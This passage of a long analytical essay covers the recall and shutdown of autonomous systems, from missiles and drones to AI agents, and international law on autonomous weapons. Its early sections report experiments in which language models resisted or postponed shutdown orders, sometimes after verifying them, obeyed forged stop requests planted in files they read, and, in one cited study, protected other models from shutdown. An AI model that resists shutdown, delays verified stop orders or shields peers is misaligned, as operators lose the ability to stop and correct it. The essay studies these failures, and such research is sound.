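Thorstad objects that a neutral agent wastes opportunities. He compares it to a tax dodger who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be better off not having paid. Just as the tax dodger ignores how paying affects his chance of jail, the neutral agent ignores how its actions affect how long it can work. If a short run yields 2 points and a long one yields 4, an ordinary agent takes the 4 and a fully neutral one averages 3. If the long run yields 100, the neutral agent averages 51. With two equally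 likely lengths, it can lose almost half of the available points, and with ten, almost 90%.

Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the everyday meaning. They chose it because an agent that reliably prefers longer runs is liable to resist shutdown. They also argue that outside the grid, an agent rarely gets to choose when it shuts down. It does not know when people will stop it, and a neutral agent treats the probabilities of being stopped at different times as fixed and works as well as it can. On this view, the agent writing the legal summary loses 0.4 points on average by not interfering, and otherwise performs normally.

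This answer is reasonable for an agent whose operators decide how long it runs, but weaker for one that must keep itself going to do its job, such as a robot that has to recharge. In the experiments so far, agents learned to collect coins about as quickly with either reward, so the training itself takes little extra time. The researchers have not yet measured how much neutral agents achieve when the length of the run matters, which is Thorstad's concern.

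### Do language models stop when told?

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of trials. Adding a line to the prompt telling them to comply cut resistance to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of trials when told that shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task, but in only 2% when told to put shutdown above "literally any other instruction".

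Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind ran a similar but stricter test in 2025, counting anything but immediate compliance as a failure. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 7% of trials when it had no advance notice of the shutdown, and in 84% when it was instructed to allow it. When the instructions made clear that shutdown mattered more than the maths, it complied in all 1,000 trials. The same wording worked in all 500 or so trials with o3 and with o4-mini. Without it, the models had two conflicting orders and often followed the one about the maths. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the resistance better than a drive to survive.

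This makes the results less sinister, but the distinction matters less for recall, since Russell's coffee robot resists shutdown without any drive to survive. An operator in an emergency may not have written the original instructions and cannot go back to clarify them. Even a thousand trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%, which is three times the rate that US test ranges allow for flight termination equipment.

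More recent models do better, according to Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) in *ShutdownMod*. They inserted requests to stop into recorded sessions of AI agents working on software and recorded what the model did next. They tested seven models with six kinds of request at ten points in each of 150 sessions, for a total of 63,000 trials. The models could check a digital signature to see whether the request came from the real operator. They failed to stop in 0.8% of trials on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% in recorded conversations with real developers.

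In a smaller set of runs, the researchers removed the signature check. They also hid 32 fake stop requests in files and data that each model read while working. The right response to these requests was to carry on. The rates below come from Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks that agents perform by typing commands.

| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no check | Stopped by a fake request, no check |
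|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

When the models could not check who sent a request, they tended either to ignore genuine orders or to obey forged ones. A missile's radio receiver has the same problem, and a signature helps in both cases. Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the requests it could not verify and almost none of those it could verify.

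In the developer conversations, 61% of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and confirmed that the request was genuine. Kimi K3 verified one order to shut down and then postponed it because its fix was complete but not yet submitted. When told that it had nearly used up its budget and must stop, it wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Wording also affected how often the models failed to stop in those conversations, from 2.7% for plain requests to stop to 0.3% for notices that somebody had cancelled the task. Without the signature check, the model kept working in 77% of failures without refusing or asking for a delay, so a monitor that looked only for refusals would have missed them.

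Demonstrating 0.999 reliability at 95% confidence would take about 3,000 independent trials. Fable 5 had 3,000 trials on Terminal-Bench, but they are much weaker evidence because they drew on only 50 tasks and six wordings, and all of them were about software. The models may also have recognised the benchmark sessions as tests, since other AI models acting as judges put the probability that those sessions were tests at about 95% or more. For the developer conversations, the judges' average was 79%, roughly what they gave to transcripts of real use.

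Biyani and colleagues point out that they tested only what a model does once the order to stop arrives. An agent that talked its operator out of sending the order would have scored as fully compliant. They also tested only goals given in the prompt, and a model that had acquired its own goal in training might resist more.

### Copies and delegated work

Unlike a missile, an AI model may be running on thousands of machines at once. If each of 1,000 copies had an independent 99.9% chance of stopping when told, the chance that all of them would stop is only about 37%. Copies that receive the same message will probably respond alike, which makes a complete stop more likely than that, but also means that if one copy fails to stop, many others may fail too.

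Operators can end an agent's process or cut its power whatever the agent prefers, provided that every copy is on a machine they know about and control. Holtman similarly argues that corrigibility is often easy to achieve in a self-driving car, because engineers can put the emergency switch where the car cannot damage it. He finds it harder to achieve in a highly capable agent that has an internet connection and can create ways of acting that its designers never planned for.

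Actions an agent has started may continue after it stops. It may have placed orders, scheduled jobs for the night or handed parts of the work to other agents. Stopping it halfway through a task can also cause harm. If an agent is moving a database and has deleted the old records before finishing the new ones, stopping it then loses data. Designers might give agents a minute to clean up, but being "nearly finished" is also one of the reasons models gave for not stopping. It is safer for the system around the agent to keep backups and undo half-finished steps, so that the agent never has to judge whether it has time for another step.

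Helpers are the hardest part of these designs. Nayebi's guarantee requires every helper to inherit the same five scores unchanged, while Thornley's proposal offers no guarantee. In the discussion under *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, a defender of the idea grants that a neutral agent would create helpers if they improved its work at every possible shutdown time. But the defender argues that exact copies would be neutral too, that altering a copy without spoiling its abilities is difficult, and that a neutral agent would not sacrifice anything to hide what it was doing. These are good points about copies, but a helper could also be another company's model or an ordinary script, which would not inherit the original agent's scores or neutrality.

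If an operator stops a group of agents through a coordinating agent, the coordinator must both stop and pass the order on to its helpers. Fortune (2026) describes a University of California study in which AI models acted to protect other models from being shut down, a behavior the researchers call "peer preservation". A coordinator that reliably stops when told might therefore fail to stop its helpers. Operators could bypass the coordinator by sending the order to each helper directly, or by giving each helper a permission that expires every few minutes unless the operator renews it. Without renewal, a helper would lose access to its tools and accounts, much as the bomber crews of 1958 turned back when they heard nothing.

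## Who gains from removing or disabling recall?

The receivers, stop codes and expiring permissions in these designs last only as long as the people in charge of a system want to keep them. Operators, governments and customers sometimes have good reasons to remove them.

### Operators who lose missions to jamming

In the off-switch game, the supervisor's answer always arrives. Suppose instead that it fails to arrive with probability p, because of jamming or a broken radio. As before, the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and -10 with probability 0.4, so acting without asking is worth 2 on average, and asking is worth 6 if the answer arrives.

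A machine that treats silence as an order to stop gets 6 on average when the link works and 0 when it fails. If the link fails with probability p, the machine's average payoff is 6(1 - p), which falls below the payoff of 2 without a receiver once p exceeds two thirds. Above that threshold, the operator would do better to remove the receiver.

If a machine proceeds unless it receives a recall order, the payoff is 6 when the link works and 2 when it fails. If the link fails with probability p, listening for the order has an expected payoff of 6(1 - p) + 2p = 6 - 4p. This never falls below 2, so the operator has no reason to stop listening. But the bad action still goes ahead whenever the link fails.

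| Chance that the answer is lost | Value if silence means stop | Value if silence means go | Bad actions per 100 if silence means go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4 |
| 50% | 3.0 | 4.0 | 20 |
| 80% | 1.2 | 2.8 | 32 |

An operator who cares only about the average outcome would choose "go" at every level of jamming in this example, because acting blind has a positive value. If that value were negative, "stop" would be better. The onboard guidance that spread in Ukraine follows the "go" rule.

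So far the operator has borne the whole loss from a bad action. Suppose instead that the operator counts only 2 of the 10, because the rest falls on bystanders. Acting without asking is then worth 0.6 × 10 - 0.4 × 2 = 5.2 to the operator, and stopping on silence becomes the worse choice once p passes about 13%. Even a perfect link adds only 0.8, which may not cover the cost of the equipment. Operators therefore have less reason to keep recall when more of the harm from their mistakes falls on other people.

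### Governments that want to be unable to turn back

A government may not want recall even if every link works. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a party to a conflict can gain by giving up some of its choices, as long as the other side knows it has done so.

The usual illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. Suppose a driver who swerves alone gets -1 and the other gets +1. If both swerve, each gets 0, and if neither does, they crash and each gets -10. Either driver should keep going only if the other is more than 90% likely to swerve. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window in full view can no longer swerve, so the opponent's best choice is to swerve and lose 1 instead of 10. The tactic ends in a crash if the opponent isn't looking or has also thrown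 out their steering wheel.

A country that can recall its missiles after launch may deter attacks less well, because an enemy could pressure it to do so. Suppose the enemy attacks and the country fires back. During the missiles' half hour of flight, the enemy could demand that the country destroy them, and threaten a second, larger attack if it refuses. Leaders who can comply might do so. If they have no way to comply, the demand is useless, and an enemy who foresees this has less reason to attack in the first place.

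The option to back out weakens a threat less when the crash would be worse. If each driver loses 1,000 in a crash instead of 10, neither should keep going unless the other is more than 99.9% likely to swerve. By the same reasoning, a country that would recall its missiles half the time could still deter a nuclear attack, because the enemy would face a 50% chance of destruction. Schelling's argument is stronger in smaller conflicts, where the enemy could bear the loss if it guessed wrong.

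Giving up recall in secret does not make a threat more credible. Frankel's disable code turns off a missile's destruct circuit, but the enemy could not see whether anyone had sent the code, so it would not make retaliation look any more certain.

### Leaders who might launch too early

Recall could also make leaders readier to fire. Supporters of launch on warning, the policy of firing before the enemy's missiles land, expect it to deter a first strike against missiles in their silos. Frankel pointed out that the policy won't deter an enemy who doubts that leaders would really launch, and there is good reason for doubt when leaders have only a few minutes to assemble, study the warning and decide. Frankel thought the extra 20 minutes or so that a destruct system allows would make the threat to launch at least some of the missiles more believable, and so a better deterrent.

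Recall makes it more believable that leaders will launch missiles, but less believable that they will let them arrive. The argument from the game of chicken concerns the second effect, so it doesn't contradict the first.

The danger of recallable missiles is that leaders would launch more often. Frankel raised the possibility that a president might "play chicken" with missiles in flight, but replied that 40 years of nuclear history hardly suggested it. That history is weak evidence, because no president in those years had a nuclear missile that could be called back. The bombers of 1958 are a closer comparison. The Air Force was more willing to launch them because they could turn back.

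Whether recall prevents more mistaken strikes than it encourages depends on how often it fails. A recall system that fails one time in 20 reduces mistaken strikes only if leaders who have it launch on fewer than 20 times as many false alarms as leaders who don't. If they would launch on one false alarm in 100 without recall and 30 in 100 with it, mistaken strikes rise from 1 to 1.5 per 100 false alarms. If recall takes six steps, each 95% reliable, the limit drops to less than four times as many launches. Even these limits are too high, because the other country may see the missiles coming and fire back before anyone destroys them.

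### Buyers who distrust the seller

A customer may want recall but not want the manufacturer to have it. Ukraine's drone forces had this problem in October 2026 with Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's Starlink satellite internet service. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian communications specialist, reported that the terminals on drones now worked only up to 100 mph (about 160 km/h). According to The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (2026), he said the armed forces had received no warning and the change had disrupted a number of missions. Jet-powered drones could no longer use the service.

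Who ordered the limit is in dispute. *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (Banco and Slattery, 2026) cites unnamed sources for the claim in its title. On 24 October, after President Zelenskyy announced that service was back to normal, Elon Musk acknowledged that SpaceX had throttled Starlink. He wrote that using the civilian service for offensive drone strikes "has never been allowed, nor should it be". But he maintained that the US government controlled any changes to Starshield (Associated Press, *Elon Musk says he cut back Starlink access in Ukraine*, 2026).

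Whoever was responsible, somebody outside Ukraine was able to stop a whole class of its drone missions for more than a week. This power was much cruder than recall, since it would block justified attacks along with mistaken ones. It also threatened Ukraine's own ability to recall its drones, because a drone that loses its only link can't receive an order to break off. The obvious protection is to buy drones that need no outside link, but nobody can recall those either unless they have some other link.

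Buyers of the F-35, an American stealth fighter, had worried about something similar in March 2025 because of a rumour that Washington could disable the aircraft remotely. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that two US allies were publicly reconsidering which fighters to buy, amid tensions with Washington. The Pentagon office that runs the programme replied, "There is no kill switch." *There Is No Kill Switch*, an article on the website of the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, traces the idea to an unsubstantiated rumour on social media.

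The United States may not need a kill switch to disable exported F-35s. Fortune's *Trump's trade war could claim a new victim* (2025) includes a warning that the F-35 depends on constant upgrades under US control, and that delaying them could leave a whole fleet unable to fight. TWZ's *You Don't Need a Kill Switch to Hobble Exported F-35s* makes a similar argument based on the aircraft's largely American supply chain. When TWZ asked how the United States could disconnect a country from parts of the programme, the Pentagon office answered that "well-established agreements" gave all operators what they needed. Lockheed Martin told Fortune that it delivers all the infrastructure and data customers need to sustain the aircraft. Both sides could be right, because a buyer may have everything it needs now and still depend on the United States for future upgrades.

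Withholding upgrades grounds aircraft slowly and cannot turn back one already in the air, so it is not recall. But it may worry a country deciding whether it could rely on its fighters in a long war just as much as a kill switch would.

The chips that run AI systems have caused the same suspicion between rivals. In the summer of 2025, China's cyber regulator summoned the American company Nvidia over its H20 chips. The regulator cited American AI experts for its claim that Nvidia's chips "have location tracking and can remotely shut down the technology" (quoted in Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*).

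Nvidia denied the rumour that its chips contain kill switches and said it would never build one. David Reber Jr., its chief security officer, wrote the company's reply, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). In NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, he also objects to American proposals to make kill switches compulsory. The chips run medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, and he argues that a built-in switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He compares it to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to say this, since few customers abroad would want a chip that the US government could turn off.

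Reber's argument is strong against a switch that is secret or controlled by someone else, but much weaker against recall by the owner. He accepts features such as remotely wiping a lost phone because they are optional and the user controls them. An army's stop command for its own drones is closer to that than to the dealer's remote control.

His historical example only partly supports his argument. The Clipper Chip of 1993 encrypted messages but kept a way for the US government to read them. In 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze published its best-known flaw, which let users block the government's access and still use the encryption. Clipper is therefore a better example of people disabling a built-in control than of criminals hijacking one.

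The US military has also been suspicious of a supplier. In early 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, a supply chain risk. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over his department. The official case for the decision relied on Anthropic having a backdoor into Claude after delivery.

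Anthropic had no way to stop a model it had already delivered to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and by then the government no longer disputed this. If the company had discovered a dangerous fault in a delivered model, it could have warned the military. It could not directly see how the military used Claude, and its limits on that use existed only in contracts. The government version had a monitor that scored the risk of each prompt, but the monitor could not intervene and Anthropic could not read the scores.

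The district court ruled in August 2026 that the Pentagon had acted unlawfully. In September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's decision in a parallel case under a different statute. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as still open in November, after Anthropic asked the appeals court to rehear it.

### Why outsiders can hardly check

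Nvidia has to persuade China that its chips contain no kill switch, and a government that promised to keep its weapons recallable would have to persuade its rivals that the weapons can be recalled. Both claims are difficult to prove because the code for either function may be a few lines in a very large program.

Suppose inspectors pick ten of a country's 400 missiles at random and ask it to launch them unarmed and destroy them in flight. If 40 of the 400 have no working destruct circuit, the inspectors have about a 66% chance of picking at least one of those 40. But if the country can turn the circuit off with a software update, all 400 circuits could work during the test and be disabled the next day.

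The inspectors could take a digital fingerprint of the software, a short number that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the program. To check it, they would have to return and read the program directly from the missile's memory, since altered software could report the old fingerprint. Few armed forces would let a rival do that to a weapon on alert. The inspectors would also probably have left by the time a war began, when the temptation to remove recall is greatest.

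Putting the recall function in separate hardware would make it harder to remove unnoticed, but would also let inspectors learn more about it, including where the antenna is, what frequency it uses and how the receiver checks a code. An enemy needs the same facts to jam or forge the recall order. Under Frankel's design, the owner's command centre would regularly contact each missile in its launcher to confirm that the destruct circuit worked. A rival who watched those checks would be much surer that recall existed, but might also learn the frequencies and listening times that Frankel wanted to keep secret.

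A country can promise to keep recall and then secretly remove it, and it knows its rivals can too. Each may therefore remove recall for fear of being the only one whose weapons an enemy can stop.

### Reasons to keep it

Recall can save money if the system is expensive and able to return. If one launch in five ends with the aircraft being recalled and returning safely, recall saves an average of $20,000 per launch on a hypothetical $100,000 interceptor. On a $350 drone it would save $70, far less than the $2,500 that a long spool of fibre-optic cable now costs. Owners of cheap drones therefore have the weakest financial reason to keep recall, and armies use these drones in the largest numbers.

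The risk of friendly fire is a stronger motive to keep recall, because the operator's own side suffers the whole loss. As in the off-switch example, an operator who bears all the harm will tolerate a much worse link before abandoning it. An air defence crew with friendly aircraft nearby has more reason to want a working abort than a crew firing into enemy territory.

Legal liability can be a reason to install recall or to leave it out. A company that can show it stopped a faulty machine quickly will probably pay for less damage. But Frankel noted that the ability to stop a missile after launch implies a responsibility to use it. An owner who has a stop command and fails to send it is easier to blame than one who never had the equipment, so a cautious lawyer might advise against installing it. That advice would no longer hold if the law also blamed owners for leaving recall out.

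Recall also gives leaders control over their own forces. The Soviet leadership accepted the risk of enemy interference so that it could disable its launchers, and a government that fears mutiny more than spying might make the same choice about missiles in flight. It would still depend on crews to maintain the receivers, and those crews serve under the officers a recall would overrule.

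## Can recallability serve as a legal line for autonomous weapons?

Owners who would gain from removing recall might keep it if the law required them to. No treaty in force bans a weapon solely because nobody can stop it after launch, and a ban that broad would cover every bullet and artillery shell. But the laws of war do require attackers to call off some attacks, and governments have argued for more than a decade about how much control people must keep over weapons that choose their own targets.

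### Existing duties to stop

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires that an attack "be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military, or that the harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. The United States has not ratified the protocol. However, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that watches over the laws of war, regards a similar duty as customary law, which binds every country and requires each side to do "everything feasible" to call off such an attack.

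The precautions feasible for an attacker depend on the weapons it has bought. A commander who learns that a missile's target is a school must use the missile's data link to stop it, but breaks no rule by failing to stop a missile that has no link. The law thus matches Frankel's observation that the power to stop a missile brings a responsibility to use it. Article 57 also requires attackers to take feasible precautions when they choose their weapons, so an army that owns both kinds of missile may have to use the recallable one near civilians, though armies do not have to buy recallable missiles.

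The Pentagon comes closer to using recall as a line. Its Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and rewritten in 2023, defines a class of autonomous weapons whose operators can stop an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". These weapons are exempt from the senior-level review that most other autonomous weapons need when they defend crewed bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks. The 2012 version of the exemption ruled out human targets, and the 2023 version allows only equipment as targets.

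The directive does not ban autonomous weapons that lack such supervision, but senior officials have to review them before development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in an urgent case. A power to stop a weapon therefore affects only how much scrutiny it gets. The directive also leaves "unacceptable" undefined. If a battery shoots down one friendly jet before its crew intervenes, lawyers could argue either way about whether the battery meets the definition.

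Under the 2012 version of the directive, a weapon that cannot finish an attack in the time its commander intended must itself end the attack or get further human input before continuing. The 2023 version extends this rule to a weapon that cannot finish the attack within the area the commander intended. Both versions require clear procedures for operators to switch functions on and off.

The 2012 version also limits what some weapons on uncrewed vehicles may do when they lose communications. A weapon meant to attack only targets a person has selected must not pick a new one, but it may still attack the one it already has. A drone that homes in on a vehicle its pilot marked before the jamming started would comply.

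People disagree about how well these categories fit current weapons. Tan (2026) argued in July, in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, that they need an update because the Pentagon is pushing AI into its weapons while nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

In 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in general. The "governable" principle calls for the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". The Pentagon's advisers had proposed "human or automated" disengagement, but the final wording doesn't specify who or what should stop the system. The principle also applies only to unintended behaviour, so it would not cover a case like the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, where the bomb hit the location its planners had chosen but they had the wrong address for their target.

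The clearest legal requirement for a stop function is in a civilian law, the European Union's AI Act. Article 14 requires makers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to give human overseers a "stop" button or a similar way to interrupt the system, where appropriate and proportionate. The system must halt "in a safe state", the step of a recall that is easiest to forget. The requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to 2 December 2027 for most such systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products like machinery. The act does not cover systems used only for military purposes.

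### The wording at the United Nations

Governments discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty whose mine protocol sets failure rates for self-destruct mechanisms. Its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has spent years drafting a text on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The GGE's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December, includes a clause on recall under which states should ensure that these weapons can be "deactivated in a timely manner" and/or have a built-in way to destroy, disable or neutralise themselves.

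Because of the "and/or", a weapon with no receiver could satisfy this clause with a timer, as could a mine whose battery runs down after four months. The clause also gives no figure for "timely", which would have to mean less than ten seconds for the diving drone described earlier. It is one of several measures that states "should" take, whereas the draft prohibits using LAWS whose effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the laws of war require. The draft therefore gives more legal weight to foreseeing a weapon's effects than to being able to recall it.

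States kept rewriting the draft until September 2026, so the clause is better evidence of what they were willing to discuss than of what they agreed. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the group's chair later told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September.

Paragraph 25 of that report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". According to the United Nations transcript of the session, the chair stressed that the test is what a system is capable of. A weapon that can run without intervention therefore falls under the description even if an operator is watching it, ready to switch it off. Recall cannot take a weapon out of the category, but at most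 it could help to make the weapon acceptable.

The chair also distinguished between a group of targets that personnel have identified, such as a particular formation, and a class of targets from which the system chooses. On this reading, only a system that makes that choice is autonomous. A drone that can only follow the vehicle its pilot marked would probably not count as autonomous, even though nobody can recall it once the link is lost. It probably would count if its software could also switch to another vehicle.

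In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari notes that earlier drafts required the parts of a system to be "functionally integrated", while the adopted text requires only that they operate together. In a network, one sensor may find a target, another may confirm it and a third machine may fire, and these roles can change from one attack to the next. Sari worries that nobody may be able to say in advance which combination counts as the weapon. The same uncertainty would be a problem for a recall rule, because stopping the drone that found the target does not prevent the attack if a different drone is about to strike.

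The wording on control also changed. The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but by the final stage delegates were discussing "control and human judgment". According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the older phrase but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Türkiye stated for the record that it did not read these words as requiring constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. A government with this view could sign the text and still build weapons that no one can stop in flight.

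Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) nevertheless treats the adopted report as a sufficient starting point, though it criticizes the report for understating the progress made. The decision fell to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva in November 2026, where most governments wanted a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts 98 of the convention's 128 parties as supporters.

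The conference works by consensus, so a single refusal can block a decision. According to Jurist, a legal news service, the United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, writes that at about two in the morning on 21 November, the last night, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they were gone by half past three.

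The conference instead told the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only at the end of the drafting whether it will be binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a significant step forward. Under this procedure, as Løvold points out, either Russia or the United States can veto binding rules. A binding recall requirement is therefore unlikely to come from this forum before 2029, if it comes at all.

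### How much a power to stop is worth

Some officials and scholars would accept an autonomous weapon if a person can stop it. The American exemption for supervised defences is the closest policy to this view, but it covers only one kind of task. The view has practical appeal because a crew cannot approve every shot in a large raid but may still spot a friendly aircraft and stop the weapon from firing on it.

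In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, a report for an academic committee on robot arms control, Amoroso and Tamburrini think that the power to stop a weapon is seldom enough. They want human control to keep a malfunction from harming civilians, ensure that someone is legally answerable, and leave decisions over people's lives to a moral agent.

A working stop command clearly helps with malfunctions. It helps less with assigning blame, because an operator who had only four seconds to stop a mistake has a good excuse, unlike one who watched it unfold for ten minutes. American investigators found no negligence in the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado. A stop command also doesn't ensure that a person exercises moral agency, because the machine attacks if the operator says nothing, whether the operator thought hard about the target or was looking at another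 screen.

Amoroso and Tamburrini rank control in five levels:

1. A person picks the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program picks the target and a person must approve.
4. A program picks and attacks, and a person can override or abort.
5. A program does all of it after activation.

The proposal would make the top two levels the rule. It would allow abort alone only under an internationally agreed exception for weapons, such as the American Phalanx gun or Israel's Iron Dome, that defend sites or vehicles with people in them. It would rule out the fifth level altogether.

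An abort option gives weaker control than an approval requirement because, again, the attack goes ahead if no answer arrives. Suppose a program proposes 100 attacks, five of them on wrong targets. The supervisor judges every attack correctly, but one answer in ten never arrives. If the weapon needs approval, no wrong attack goes ahead, but the army misses an average of 9.5 attacks on correct targets. If the weapon attacks unless someone aborts, the army misses none of those, but an average of 0.5 wrong attacks go ahead. Most commanders would prefer the second arrangement, which is a reason to expect pressure against any rule that requires approval.

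Amoroso and Tamburrini concede in a footnote that some defensive systems have to respond faster than a human can. This weakens their exception, since an abort that comes too late is not much of a safeguard. What makes a Phalanx tolerable must then be mostly that it fires at incoming shells and missiles, close to a ship, with nobody inside the target. That is a limit on targets and area. (It is not a perfect one. The Patriot's computer also thought it was firing at a missile.)

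The Dutch position relies least on recall. In 2015 two advisory bodies to the Dutch government defined an autonomous weapon as one that people deploy knowing that an attack, "once launched, cannot be stopped by human intervention". By this definition, a weapon is autonomous partly because it cannot be recalled. But the advisers did not think this made the weapon unacceptable. They placed human control in a "wider loop", in which commanders choose the kind of target, the weapon and the conditions of use. On this reasoning, if those choices are sound, the weapon does not need to be stoppable later. Cummings's argument for certification before launch has much the same structure.

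Amoroso and Tamburrini accept relying largely on planning for targets whose location is known in advance, though they still want a person to confirm that nothing has changed. They object to relying on it for weapons that search for targets. A state owes civilians a duty of care during an attack, and it cannot fulfil that duty if no one can influence the weapon. The problem is worse for a weapon that circles for hours, because the conditions that justified launching it may no longer hold.

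Suppose civilians arrive at a site at random, on average once every ten hours. The chance that some have arrived since the commander last looked is 1 − e^(−t/10), where t is the time since that look in hours. This is about 0.2% for a shell that flies for one minute and 18% for a drone that circles for two hours. The commander's judgement before launch is therefore barely out of date when the shell lands, and nobody could recall the shell in time anyway. That judgement is much less reliable for the drone, which is where recall is most useful. This counts against treating either recall or the wider loop of decisions before launch as the whole of human control.

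### Seven weapons under a recall rule

A recall rule could apply to all weapons or only to those that pick their own targets. The table sorts seven kinds of weapon under both versions. A weapon that attacks whatever sets it off counts as picking its own target.

| Weapon | Can people stop it after launch or activation? | Picks its own target? | Rule for all weapons | Rule for autonomous weapons only |
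|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | No, though a timer may disable it | Yes | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Torpedo | Only while it trails a working guidance wire | Often, once its own sonar takes over | Allowed with a wire | Allowed with a wire |
| Ballistic missile | No | No | Forbidden | Not covered |
| Anti-radar loitering munition | Not in the fire-and-forget versions | Yes | Forbidden | Forbidden |
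| Cruise missile with a data link | Yes, until it is too late to turn | Usually not | Allowed | Usually not covered |
| Supervised air-defence battery | The next shot, yes; a shot already fired, often not | Yes, in automatic mode | Depends on whether the rule covers the battery or each shot | Same |
| Drone that homes by itself after jamming | Yes before the jamming, no afterwards | No, if it keeps to the target its pilot marked | Depends on when the test applies | Not covered |

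A recallability rule for all weapons would forbid most of what armies now fire, including nuclear missiles, for which recall would matter most. No nuclear power would agree to it. Limiting the rule to autonomous weapons is more realistic, but it would allow those missiles because people choose their targets.

The narrower rule would also forbid weapons that governments have long accepted. Israel's Harpy, an anti-radar munition that Amoroso and Tamburrini use as an example, has been in service since the 1990s. It circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives on it. Harpy selects its own target and nobody stops it, but it attacks a type of object that civilians seldom own. The rule would cover anti-vehicle mines, which remain lawful within the limits of the mine protocol, and would have covered CAPTOR, a deep-sea mine that waited for submarines.

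More worryingly, both versions of the rule would allow a small quadcopter that searches a town for men of military age, chooses among them and attacks, as long as an operator could call it off over a working radio link. It would pass even if the operator had twenty of them in the air and never looked at most of their choices. Amoroso and Tamburrini would reject this weapon because abort is the only control and the weapon is not defending anybody. The American directive would require senior review.

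A rule that a weapon must be recallable at launch is easy to meet but means little an hour later, when the drone may be jammed. No weapon could meet a rule that requires recall until impact, because an order given in the last seconds of an attack comes too late. A workable rule would have to set a cut-off, such as ten seconds before impact.

If a treaty required weapons to remain recallable until impact, and an enemy jammed the link a minute before, the weapon could comply only by aborting on its own. A recall rule that still applies under jamming would therefore require armies to build weapons that abort whenever they lose contact. Armies that turned to onboard guidance because of jamming are unlikely to accept such a rule. They might accept one with an exception for jamming, but that exception would cover the conditions in which Ukraine and Russia now fight.

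### Limits that need no link

Other limits keep working after contact with the weapon is lost. The December draft proposed restricting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a weapon may carry out on its own. A time limit needs only a clock or a battery that runs out. An area limit needs accurate positioning, which an enemy can prevent by forging satellite signals. A limit on target type depends on the weapon's sensors and software identifying targets correctly.

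A hypothetical case can illustrate how much such limits achieve compared with recall. LOCAAS, the small searching weapon that the Pentagon never fielded, could search 62 square miles, or about 160 square kilometres. Suppose there is one civilian vehicle per square kilometre, the weapon mistakes one in 1,000 of them for a target, and it finds no real target first. The chance that it attacks a civilian vehicle is 1 − 0.999^160, or about 15%.

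| | No recall | Recall that works 74% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Searches 160 square kilometres | 14.8% | 3.9% |
| Searches 20 square kilometres | 2.0% | 0.5% |

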